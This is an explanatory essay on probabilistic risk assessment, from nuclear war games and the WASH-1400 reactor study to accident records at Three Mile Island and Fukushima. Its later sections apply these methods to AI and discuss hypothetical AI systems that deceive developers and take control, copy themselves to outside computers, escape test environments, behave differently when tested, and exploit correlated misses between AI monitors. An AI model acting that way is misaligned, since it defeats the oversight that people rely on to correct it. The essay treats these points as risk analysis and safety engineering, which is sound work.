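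Running a war game many times doesn't establish the probability of nuclear war. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a blog post, discusses a game about a war between the United States and China. The organisers ran it 15 times, and three of the runs, or 20%, ended in general nuclear war. Even if the runs were a random sample of possible wars, that result would be compatible with a true figure anywhere between about 4% and 48%. They were not a random sample, because the organisers chose the conditions and left out ethics and wider politics. The game also assumed that a war was under way, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such a war is. If the chance of one is 1% a year, a 20% chance of escalation gives an annual probability of general nuclear war of 0.2%. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the probability falls to 0.02%.

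The organisers instead wanted to find out which features of a war would make nuclear use more likely. Comparing the runs is a reasonable way to do this. One conclusion was that American diplomacy mattered much more than nuclear threats.

### The methods US agencies use

A National Academies committee spent seven months in classified meetings asking US agencies how they assess nuclear risks. To assess the risk of nuclear war, officials responsible for strategy relied heavily on intelligence assessments, along with exercises and war games. The Joint Staff's strategic stability office, for example, said it mostly used intelligence-based assessments, with some scenarios and games. The committee found few attempts to analyse the overall risk of nuclear war. It did not judge how well the agencies assessed risk, and its survey did not cover every method in use.

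One exception was a tool at US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. Analysts there use it to assess the risk that deterrence will fail with each nuclear-armed adversary, and they update the assessments daily. They briefed the president on the results at least twice early in the Russia–Ukraine crisis. The tool does not produce numerical probabilities, and its official scope excludes minor conflicts, accidental launches and new technologies such as AI.

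The survey also found that US intelligence agencies study what adversaries intend and can do but, for reasons of legal oversight, do not analyse how adversaries' actions interact with American plans. Strategic Command does study how an adversary would reason. But the National Academies think scenarios would force analysts to pay more attention to how each side reacts to the other, and in Schelling's model those reactions turn a small danger into a large one.

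### Too much detail and too few scenarios

The National Academies describe a tradeoff in how much detail to put in a scenario. Every added detail makes the scenario less likely, but leaving out something important can make the analysis wrong.

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. A reader who finds every step likely may feel that the whole story is likely too. But the chance that all five happen is

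0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or 17%. A sixth step at 70% would reduce it to 12%. Added detail can nevertheless make a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break can't be less likely than an invasion and a break together.

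The opposite error comes from adding up an incomplete list. Suppose an analyst identifies ten separate routes to nuclear war and correctly gives each an annual probability of 0.1%, for a total of about 1%. If there are thirty more routes that nobody has thought of, each with a probability of 0.05%, the true total is about 2.5%. Each missing route is less likely than any on the list, but together they account for more than half of the risk.

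These errors push an estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. An analyst can reduce both by describing scenarios more broadly. For example, "a surprise attack avoids the radar" is more likely than "bombers reach Omaha by way of Mexico", and it includes routes the analyst hasn't imagined. But an engineer may not be able to tell from a broad description where to put the next radar.

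### Scenarios for advanced AI

The best-known recent scenario for advanced AI is "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In their story, AI systems take over more and more AI research, and progress speeds up sharply during 2027. The story has two endings. In one, developers keep racing and lose control of their systems, which eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, they slow down and people remain in control.

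Because the story gives dates, its writers could check the early part. In 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted. Most of their predictions about less measurable developments were on track. At two-thirds of the predicted pace, events that take two years in the story would take three.

Strategists who wrote about nuclear war rarely had such a check. But the AI scenario's writers graded their own predictions, and they could grade only those about the first part of the story. Most of these concerned the growth of AI abilities and the AI industry, which people can partly forecast by extending existing trends. The later claims, that AI systems will deceive their developers and then take control, are harder to forecast that way. In the five-step example, the chance of the whole story rises from 17% to 34% once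 the first two steps have happened, but that calculation still relies on untested estimates of 70% for each of the last three steps.

European rules now give AI developers a reason to write scenarios. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to identify the large-scale risks those models pose and to write scenarios for each. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. They use the scenarios to model each risk and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words.

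The duty to look beyond the four named risks is sensible because the list may be incomplete. However, the code lets companies decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. A company could repeat the mistake RAND criticised in war games by writing scenarios in which its AI system misbehaves only in ways that its monitoring can detect. People who did not design the safeguards, and who are free to look for ways around them, would probably write more useful scenarios.

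Scenarios are better for finding weaknesses than for estimating probabilities, because a single plausible scenario can reveal a weakness. The Air Force had good reason to protect its bombers whether the annual chance of a Soviet attack was 5% or 0.5%, since the protection cost little compared with what it might lose. Similarly, if a scenario shows that nobody would notice an AI agent copying itself to an outside computer, the developer can fix the problem without knowing how likely it is. Developers need probabilities when they have more weaknesses than they can fix. Reactor engineers had that problem in the 1970s and turned to probabilistic risk assessment.

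## Fault trees and event trees

American officials commissioned the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants in 1972. Fifteen years earlier, they had published a study that described a severe reactor accident without calculating how likely it was.

### A worst case without a probability

The earlier study was the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. The Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States at the time. In the study's worst case, a reactor suddenly loses its cooling water, then the emergency cooling fails, and so does the containment building that should keep radioactive material in. Up to 3,400 people die, 43,000 are injured and property damage reaches $7 billion, according to the Environment & Society Portal's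 *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

The AEC estimated the probability of this accident only by polling experts. They put it at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* by the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021). The AEC admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

In 1964 a congressional committee asked for an update of the 1957 study. Reactors had become larger since then, and the new worst case could kill perhaps 45,000 people. The AEC also wanted to know how likely such an accident was. A contractor used the little operating experience available to estimate one major accident in 500 reactor-years, or two a year if the country built 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, based on judgment and failure data, was between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The two estimates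 differed by a factor of at least 200,000. AEC staff considered them useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

### How WASH-1400 calculated a probability

By the early 1970s a senator was asking for the unpublished update, and a court had ordered the AEC to consider more hazards in its environmental reports. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. His team of about 60 people took three years and spent about $4 million. Congress abolished the AEC before they finished, so its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published their work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400.

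The team began with initiating events, the first things to go wrong. One type is a loss of coolant, as when a pipe breaks and water escapes. Another is a "transient", any event that requires the reactor to shut down, such as losing power from the grid. Even after shutdown, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, and if nothing carries it away, the fuel eventually melts.

For each initiating event, the team drew an event tree, which works forward in time and branches at each safety system. The branches show whether the reactor shuts down, whether the emergency cooling starts, and whether the containment holds or leaks. Every path through a tree is one possible accident, and there were thousands of them.

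The probabilities for the branches came from fault trees, which engineers at Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. A fault tree starts with a system's failure and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Where several smaller failures must all occur, an AND gate joins them, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. Where any one of them is enough, an OR gate joins them, and the analyst can add their probabilities if they are small.

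For the bottom level of the fault trees, the team collected failure rates for pumps, valves and pipes, and estimated how often operators and maintenance workers make mistakes. They could then estimate how likely a whole system was to fail, even if no such system had ever failed. Finally, they worked out the harm accidents could cause, using 140,000 combinations of the amount of radioactive material released, the weather and the number of people nearby.

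The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors the country expected to have by 1980, that is 1 in 200 a year, or about an 18% chance of at least one melt in 40 years. Most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. The team estimated the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, so about one core melt in 5,000 would be that bad.

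The chance of a core melt in the 1974 draft was 1 in 17,000, which surprised the people who had commissioned the study. Many officials had assumed it was one in a million, almost sixty times lower, and Rasmussen himself had given the AEC a rough estimate of that size in 1973, before his team had done much work on fault trees. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and events that disabled several systems together, rather than from the sudden break of a huge pipe or the reactor vessel, which engineers had spent more effort on.

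### Two pumps

A small example shows how the calculation works and where it can go wrong. Suppose a plant needs emergency cooling 0.01 times a year, or once a century on average. It has two pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails 1 time in 100. The event tree has one branch, at which the cooling works or fails. The fault tree for failed cooling is an AND gate with the two pumps under it. The accident rate is

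0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million a year.

Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. But both pumps may have the same defective part, one mechanic may have left both switched off, or a flood may reach them together. Engineers call these common-cause failures.

Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both. The chance of a shared failure is then 0.001, and the chance that a given pump fails by itself is 0.009. The accident rate becomes

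0.01 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million a year. If all failures are shared, the second pump is useless and the rate is 100 in a million. The table also shows what happens if the owner buys a third pump that is exposed to the same shared causes.

| Share of pump failures that disable every pump | Accidents per million years with two pumps | Accidents per million years with three pumps |
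|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 11 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| All | 100 | 100 |

If the pumps fail independently, adding the third makes the plant a hundred times safer. If a tenth of the failures come from causes the pumps share, adding it makes almost no difference, and the owner would do better to find out what those causes are. An analyst who knows the exact failure rate of a single pump could still be wrong about the accident rate by a factor of ten or more.

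Reactor makers had produced some absurdly small accident probabilities before WASH-1400. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, warned about transients in which the reactor fails to shut down. He estimated that shutdown systems fail about once in 1,000 attempts, allowing for common causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. General Electric put the odds of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion. An AEC adviser, Stephen Hanauer, complained of "fake probabilities", and experts in three countries gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany. It is easy to arrive at a number like General Electric's by assuming that safeguards fail independently. On that assumption, five safeguards that each fail 1 time in 1,000 would all fail together one time in a quadrillion.

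### The Lewis review

Critics attacked WASH-1400 when it came out, especially its executive summary, which compared reactor accidents with air crashes, earthquakes and meteorites. The NRC now says that the team presented its low probabilities with an assurance that masked their uncertainty. In 1977 the agency asked seven specialists, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure that it was less certain than Rasmussen's team had claimed. The team had allowed for an error of a factor of five either way, or a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

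Lewis and his colleagues found errors in both directions in the Reactor Safety Study. Some failure rates came from only a few data points, and others from equipment in ordinary industrial use, which might behave differently in the heat and steam of a reactor accident. The Reactor Safety Study examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences. One of the two had an automatic device that cut the calculated chance of a melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten, and many other reactors didn't have it. On the other hand, the study gave plant staff little credit for improvising in an emergency.

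A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 was an example of both problems. It burned through cables belonging to safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Builders had broken the rules for keeping such cables apart. Five and a half hours into the fire, operators lost control of the last of the eleven valves that kept the pressure low, and their only source of extra water was a small pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time. WASH-1400 had not identified fire as an important way for an accident to start.

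In an appendix replying to comments on their draft, Rasmussen's team analysed the fire and calculated a 1 in 300 chance that it would have melted the core. They needed the chance that the last four valves would fail earlier, when the core was hotter. The valves had failed because the compressed air tank they shared ran out, but the team assumed that valves fail at random at a steady rate, with an average life equal to the five and a half hours observed. This gave a 63% chance of an earlier failure. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same formula would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

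They also found the study very hard to check. It was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and readers had to trace calculations from one appendix to another. The team had not always labelled whether a probability came from data, a model or someone's judgment. Lewis later said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he had no reason to think Rasmussen's group had overstated or understated the risk, but that they had greatly understated the uncertainty.

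The reactor industry disagreed with part of this. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the Electric Power Research Institute's findings with the review's, concludes that WASH-1400 was probably too pessimistic and that, if it was too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. A factor of four would make the core-melt probability 1 in 5,000, which is still within the range Rasmussen's team gave.

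The NRC sided with Lewis. In January 1979 the commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, in a policy statement that their chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). They no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, but they supported wider use of PRA. Staff could use the study's numbers to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

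### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as it should. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

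In the terms of WASH-1400, the accident was a transient that became a small loss of coolant, which human error then made much worse. Rasmussen's team had named all three among the important contributors to risk. In September 1978, less than seven months before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect that finding. According to Wellock, the accident restored the study's credibility, and the NRC began to apply its findings.

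The study had not predicted the accident in detail. Rasmussen's team had analysed a reactor of the same general type from another manufacturer, so their event trees did not describe the Three Mile Island plant. The method also did not deal well with what the operators did. How often somebody forgets to open a valve is fairly easy to estimate, but these operators turned down a working safety system because of misleading instrument readings. The 1978 review had warned that staff might worsen an accident in ways that are hard to analyse. One ruined core after several hundred reactor-years also fitted poorly with an estimate of 1 in 20,000, although a single accident is not much evidence.

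### Weak points and totals

PRA now plays a major part in American reactor regulation, where the NRC combines PRA results with engineering judgment. The argument for this is that a study can rank risks correctly even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong. If every probability in a study is a third of its true value, small leaks will still appear more dangerous than a burst reactor vessel, and the plant's owner will still address the greater risk first.

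Rankings still need checking, because the errors may not be equal across systems. Overlooking a shared cause of failure makes the systems with the most duplicate parts look safest. In the pump example, a plant with three pumps appears a hundred times safer than a plant with two, although the real difference may be about 10%.

The totals have more serious problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* cites Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. Such a change reflects the analysts' assumptions more than the plants themselves. A regulator who had set a safety limit between the plants' original figures could have approved one and rejected the other.

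Later studies also found failures that WASH-1400 had missed or underestimated. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reassessed five plants in a study completed in 1990, the new problems included leaking seals on the reactor's coolant pumps and hidden connections between systems. Analysts had also found new ways to stop an accident. The agency advised caution about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the analysis might have left something out. The figure of 1 in a million for two independent pumps would fall well below that threshold.

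### PRA for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) turn the method into a procedure for general-purpose AI systems, with a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators to fill in. They object that developers usually test for a few well-known dangers without recording why they chose them or what they assumed.

Their procedure begins with a list of what they call aspects of the AI system. These include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as run programs or send messages). Assessors ask what harm each aspect could lead to, so that they consider more than the dangers already in the news.

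Assessors next trace the path from an aspect of the system to harm in society, working forward from the system and backward from the harm, much as reactor engineers use event trees and fault trees. They then judge how likely and how severe each outcome is. Their evidence can include laboratory tests, examination of the model's internal workings and experience with similar systems. For instance, to assess whether a system might access confidential data, they would analyze the possible routes and test whether the system can use them. The workbook assembles the answers into a report card with combined estimates, and the assessors record their reasons and assumptions.

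Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose a broad probability band, such as an order of magnitude, because there is too little history to support anything finer. This is sensible, but the bands widen quickly when an analyst combines them. Suppose a path to harm has three steps, and each has a probability between 1% and 10%, given the steps before it. The probability of all three is then between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and a developer could truthfully report either end.

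The written assumptions may be more useful than the ratings. One of the worst faults of WASH-1400 was that outsiders could not tell its measurements from its guesses. If an AI developer states that a rating depends on its monitoring software catching nine in ten attempts, outsiders can test whether the software does so.

### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cybercrime

SaferAI, the French organisation where Touzet and Papadatos work, has tried to put numbers on one kind of misuse. In December 2025 its researchers and their co-authors published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which contains nine models of different cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps with the help of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. They then estimated how AI would change four quantities, which in simplified form give the yearly harm:

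harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

A made-up case shows how small changes multiply. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is $10 million. Now suppose AI increases the number of groups by 20% and the attacks per group by 50%, and raises the success rate to 7%. The yearly damage rises to about $25 million, two and a half times as much, although none of the three factors rose by more than half.

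The main inputs are scores on two tests of AI hacking ability. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses flaws in real software that companies have paid people to report. A test score doesn't show how many more attacks will succeed, so the researchers asked experts to estimate how the two are related in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants can revise their answers. They also used language models to simulate experts. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from the range of answers and recalculates the harm each time, to produce a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single figure.

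The estimates suggested that attacks would be faster, more effective and aimed at a wider range of targets. The reason differed between the models, so a defence that works well against one kind of attack might do little against another. As with reactors, this may be the most practical result, because a security team can use it to decide where to look.

The simulation can't make the experts' answers more accurate. If all of them overestimate how much a high test score helps a real criminal, ten thousand runs will repeat the mistake. When one language model simulates all the experts, their agreement is weak evidence, because their answers come from the same training and share its errors, just as pumps with the same defective part can fail together.

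Cybercrime is nevertheless a good place to try the method. Attacks are common, so researchers have some data from before AI and can later compare their forecasts with what happened. But most attacks are far too small to count as catastrophes, so a model that predicted ordinary fraud well would still need new evidence before anyone relied on it to predict the collapse of a country's power supply.

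### How far the method transfers

Reactor analysts could begin with failure rates for parts such as pumps, because many similar pumps exist and an engineer can start one a thousand times and count the failures. Wisakanto and her colleagues explain that nobody can break down a neural network in this way, because it has no separate parts with known functions and failure rates. Developers can measure how the whole system behaves, and they can do this more easily than reactor engineers because they can run the same model millions of times at little cost, while nobody can melt a thousand reactor cores to collect data. But the failure rate they measure may not hold outside the test conditions. The 1978 review raised the same concern about applying data from ordinary pumps to conditions inside a damaged reactor. The concern is greater for AI because a capable system may notice that it is being tested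 and behave differently.

Completeness is also harder to achieve for AI. Rasmussen's team could not prove that they had thought of every reactor accident, but they knew that a large amount of radioactive material can escape only if the fuel melts. They could therefore start from melted fuel and ask what would have to fail. Even so, they underestimated the risk of fire. There is no known event that must occur in every AI catastrophe. The nearest equivalents are practical limits. For example, an AI agent without a network connection cannot attack a distant computer. An analyst can build a fairly complete tree for a narrow question, such as how an agent might get out of one particular test environment, but a tree for "AI causes a catastrophe" would have a very large branch for causes nobody had thought of.

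The pump example applies most directly when AI systems monitor one another, and developers often use one language model to check another's work. Suppose an AI agent tries something dangerous in 1 task in 10,000, and two monitors each miss 1 such attempt in 100. If the misses are independent, about one attempt gets past both monitors in every 100 million tasks. At a million tasks a day, that is about one every hundred days. If both monitors run on the same underlying model and half of their misses are shared, about one attempt gets past them every two days.

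The problem could be worse if the agent also runs on that model. A flaw that leads the agent to treat a dangerous action as acceptable may also lead its copies to approve it. The monitors would then miss nearly all of those attempts, and about a hundred a day would get through. Adding a third copy would help no more than the third pump did. Monitors from another developer should share fewer faults, though many developers train on similar data. A human reviewer or a plain block on network access has different weaknesses. Developers can also measure part of the problem by giving two monitors the same test cases and counting how often both fail, which is more informative than the two separate failure rates.

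The largest difference is that an AI system or the people misusing it may deliberately get around safeguards, which a pump cannot do. Wisakanto and colleagues compare an AI system to a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. It may fail in ways that no event tree includes, and a new version or further training can make last month's probabilities obsolete. Human attackers adapt as well. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts to misuse a system. Someone who makes one attempt has a 1% chance of success, but someone who tries a hundred independent methods has a 63% chance that at least one works, and can then reuse it and tell others. An analyst of misuse therefore needs to estimate how hard people will try as well as how often the safeguard works. WASH-1400 offers no example of such an estimate, because it gave no probability for sabotage.

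### Hazard analysis without probabilities

Some safety engineers think PRA is wrong to start with component failures. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a rival method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), because many modern accidents happen without any part breaking. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut off the engines too early. The sensors and software both worked as specified, so their failure rates would not have revealed the danger.

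An STPA analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions to what, and what information comes back. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it at all, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst asks why a controller might do any of these things. Often the controller has a false picture of what is happening. The method fits Three Mile Island well, because misleading information about a valve led the operators to cut the cooling.

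The method suits AI agents in some respects, because it does not require dividing a neural network into parts. The analyst can treat the agent as a controller, alongside the monitors, the staff and the company's managers. Suppose staff can pause an agent but receive its activity reports only once an hour. The analysis would show that the order to pause could come up to an hour too late, even if the agent, the monitor and the staff all did their jobs. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius tried STPA on a published safety argument for a monitored AI agent and concluded that the method can find causes that less structured methods may miss.

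STPA gives no probabilities, which Leveson regards as a strength because she thinks numbers for software design errors are mostly invented. Supporters of PRA can reply that developers still have to decide which problems to fix first. An STPA study can identify hundreds of unsafe instructions, and a developer with time to deal with only twenty will rank them somehow, if only by instinct. PRA also covers more than broken parts, since WASH-1400 included mistakes by operators and maintenance workers. STPA doesn't guarantee completeness either, because an analyst can leave a controller out of the diagram as easily as a branch out of a tree.

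In their 1978 review, Lewis and his colleagues offered a reasonable compromise: where data are too thin, analysts should use the trees to map how an accident could happen and state the limits of their knowledge, without feeling any pressure to quantify what they cannot. An AI developer could follow this advice today by measuring how often its monitors miss the same test case and putting that number in the tree. It could leave the chance that a future model will try to deceive those monitors blank, or give only an upper limit, and explain why.

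## Counts of reactor accidents and years without nuclear war

By 2026 the world's power reactors had run long enough for people to check some of the accident probabilities engineers had calculated. Nobody can check an estimate for nuclear war the same way, because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, but the years without one are also evidence.

### Predicted and observed core melts

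In 1975 Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2021 the world's reactors had run for over 19,170 reactor-years, according to DevelopmentAid's *Amid global crises, nuclear power provides energy security with increased electricity generation*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) listed 417 operating reactors in July 2026. At that number, the four and a half years since 2021 bring the total to roughly 21,000 reactor-years. If the estimate held everywhere, we would expect about one core melt by now.

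Counts of reactor accidents differ depending on which reactors are included and whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, included only commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted. His list has six accidents: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). Fuel melted in three reactors at Fukushima, so he counts eight melts. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, added four accidents from 1959 to 1967, most of them at experimental reactors. They counted Fukushima once, for a total of ten.

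The table divides 21,000 reactor-years by each count. The first two rows leave out the smaller accidents, such as the one at Saint-Laurent in 1969, when about 50 kilograms of fuel melted.

| Accidents included | Core melts | One melt per |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 3 | 7,000 reactor-years |
| The same, Fukushima as three | 5 | 4,200 reactor-years |
| All commercial reactors, Fukushima as one | 6 | 3,500 reactor-years |
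| The same, Fukushima as three | 8 | 2,600 reactor-years |
| Early and experimental reactors too, Fukushima as one | 10 | 2,100 reactor-years |
| The same, Fukushima as three | 12 | 1,800 reactor-years |

Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because each of the three reactors also adds its own years of operation to the total. That is right for estimating how many cores will melt. But the three accidents had the same cause, so they are not independent evidence that the predicted rate was wrong, and they should count as one in an estimate of how often such accidents begin. Including the experimental reactors is harder to justify for either purpose, because nobody claimed that Rasmussen's estimate applied to them.

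The rate in every row is about three to eleven times 1 in 20,000. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the range Rasmussen's team gave, the world would have had about five melts by now, which is not far from the counts of six or eight.

The estimate, however, came from a study of two American reactors, and Chernobyl and Saint-Laurent had very different designs. The United States has had one core melt at a large commercial reactor, Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be about 22%, so the American record neither confirms nor refutes the estimate. Design is a weaker reason to discount Fukushima, which had boiling-water reactors, like one of the two in the study.

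An observed rate is also easy to misuse. Two months after Fukushima, a French newspaper article put the risk of a nuclear accident in Europe over the next thirty years at more than 100%. Its writers had divided four destroyed reactors by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years, which gives about 1.2. That is an expected number of accidents, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out that it can't be a probability. If accidents are independent, it implies about a 70% chance of at least one.

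### One wave at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the power grid. Its reactors had shut down, and backup diesel generators powered the cooling. Then a tsunami more than ten metres high flooded the site.

The plant had 13 backup generators, and the wave disabled 12 of them. Raju uses them to show what happens when an analyst assumes independence. If each generator has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that exactly 12 of the 13 fail is

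13 × (0.1)¹² × 0.9 ≈ 0.00000000001

or about 1 in 100 billion. But if a wave high enough to flood them all comes once in a thousand years, the chance of losing them is about 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred million times higher.

According to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, researchers found evidence of such waves in the 1980s, after the plant was built, but both the operator and the Japanese regulator ignored it. An analyst who used that evidence could have included a large flood in the event tree.

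Some specialists in risk assessment say it is unfair to compare their results with the accident record, because many assessments cover only normal operation and failures that begin inside the plant. This may be a valid defense of the method, but people who live near a reactor need an estimate that also includes outside causes such as floods.

### Raju's test of the manufacturers' figures

Manufacturers have claimed much lower rates for their newer designs. The French company Areva put the core damage frequency of its EPR at about 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year, and the American company Westinghouse put the AP1000's at about 1 in 2 million. Officials of India's nuclear power company gave a figure of 1 in 10 million for two Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

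Raju asked how likely it was that such figures were right, given eight melts in the 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012. He assumed that accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ. The chance of exactly *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years is then

(λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) ÷ n!

a formula that statisticians call the Poisson distribution. At Areva's rate, λT is about 0.01, so even one accident would have been a surprise. Raju began by treating all rates as equally likely and used the accident record to update that belief. The probability that the true rate was as low as Areva's came out at about 5 in 10²⁴. Counting Fukushima once raised it to about 3 in 10¹⁸. He then let safety improve over time, by up to a factor of fifty since the first commercial reactors, and the two results rose to about 3 in 10¹⁶ and 1 in 10¹¹.

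Raju warns against taking these numbers as precise. A more serious objection is that none of the reactors for which Areva and Westinghouse claimed these rates was running by the end of 2012. His test shows that older reactors did not achieve the rates, but the companies had not said they did. For Areva to be right, the EPR would have to be about 740 times safer than the average reactor in Raju's record. That is hard to believe after Fukushima, but Raju's calculation rules it out only because he assumed that safety had improved by no more than a factor of fifty.

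### Whether reactors have become safer

The usual objection to all these counts is that reactors have improved. After Three Mile Island, for example, plants got full control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. After Fukushima, designers worked on ways to cool a reactor for a long time without mains power. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO, 2026) states that the margin of safety has improved since Chernobyl. If so, an average over the whole history overstates the present risk.

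Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tried four statistical models on their ten accidents and about 14,500 reactor-years. The simplest treats the accident rate as constant. Another starts with a 1990 American risk assessment and updates it with the accident data. A third allows the rate to fall steadily over time. The last reduces the weight of each year's evidence by about a fifth for every year that passes, so old accidents soon count for almost nothing. The table shows each model's estimate of the chance of a core melt per reactor-year.

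| Model | Before Fukushima | After Fukushima | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | 8% |
| Constant rate, starting from the 1990 assessment | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | 8% |
| Steadily falling rate | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | about 3 times |
| Recent years count most | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 | about 44 times |

They prefer the last model, although their paper's abstract gives that model's increase as tenfold. The 44-fold jump after one accident seems to result mostly from relying on so few years. The spread between the rows matters more than any one row. After Fukushima, the same data gave estimates that differed by a factor of sixty, depending on how the analyst expected the risk to change.

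Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated a rate of one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. They found little or no evidence that the industry had learned from past accidents, depending on which database they used. The choice of accidents also affects how much the industry appears to have improved. Half of the ten accidents that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted happened by 1969, when few reactors existed, so including experimental reactors makes the later improvement look larger.

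Even Raju's shorter list suggests some improvement. Five of his six accidents happened by the end of 1989, in about 5,000 reactor-years of operation. Only Fukushima has happened in the roughly 16,000 reactor-years since. The rate fell from one accident per 1,000 reactor-years to one per 16,000, or one per 5,300 if Fukushima's three melted cores are counted separately. The later accident rate is close to Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000, but with a single event the 95% range runs from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 600,000. Splitting the record just after an accident also makes the later period look safer than it should.

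Core melts are too rare for any model to estimate their rate precisely, so Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, counted smaller accidents as well. They collected 216 nuclear accidents and incidents from 1952 to 2014, at fuel plants and waste stores as well as reactors, and measured each by its cost in dollars. They based their main results on the 104 that cost at least $20 million. The rate of these accidents fell sharply from the 1970s and after Chernobyl, then levelled off at around 0.003 per reactor per year.

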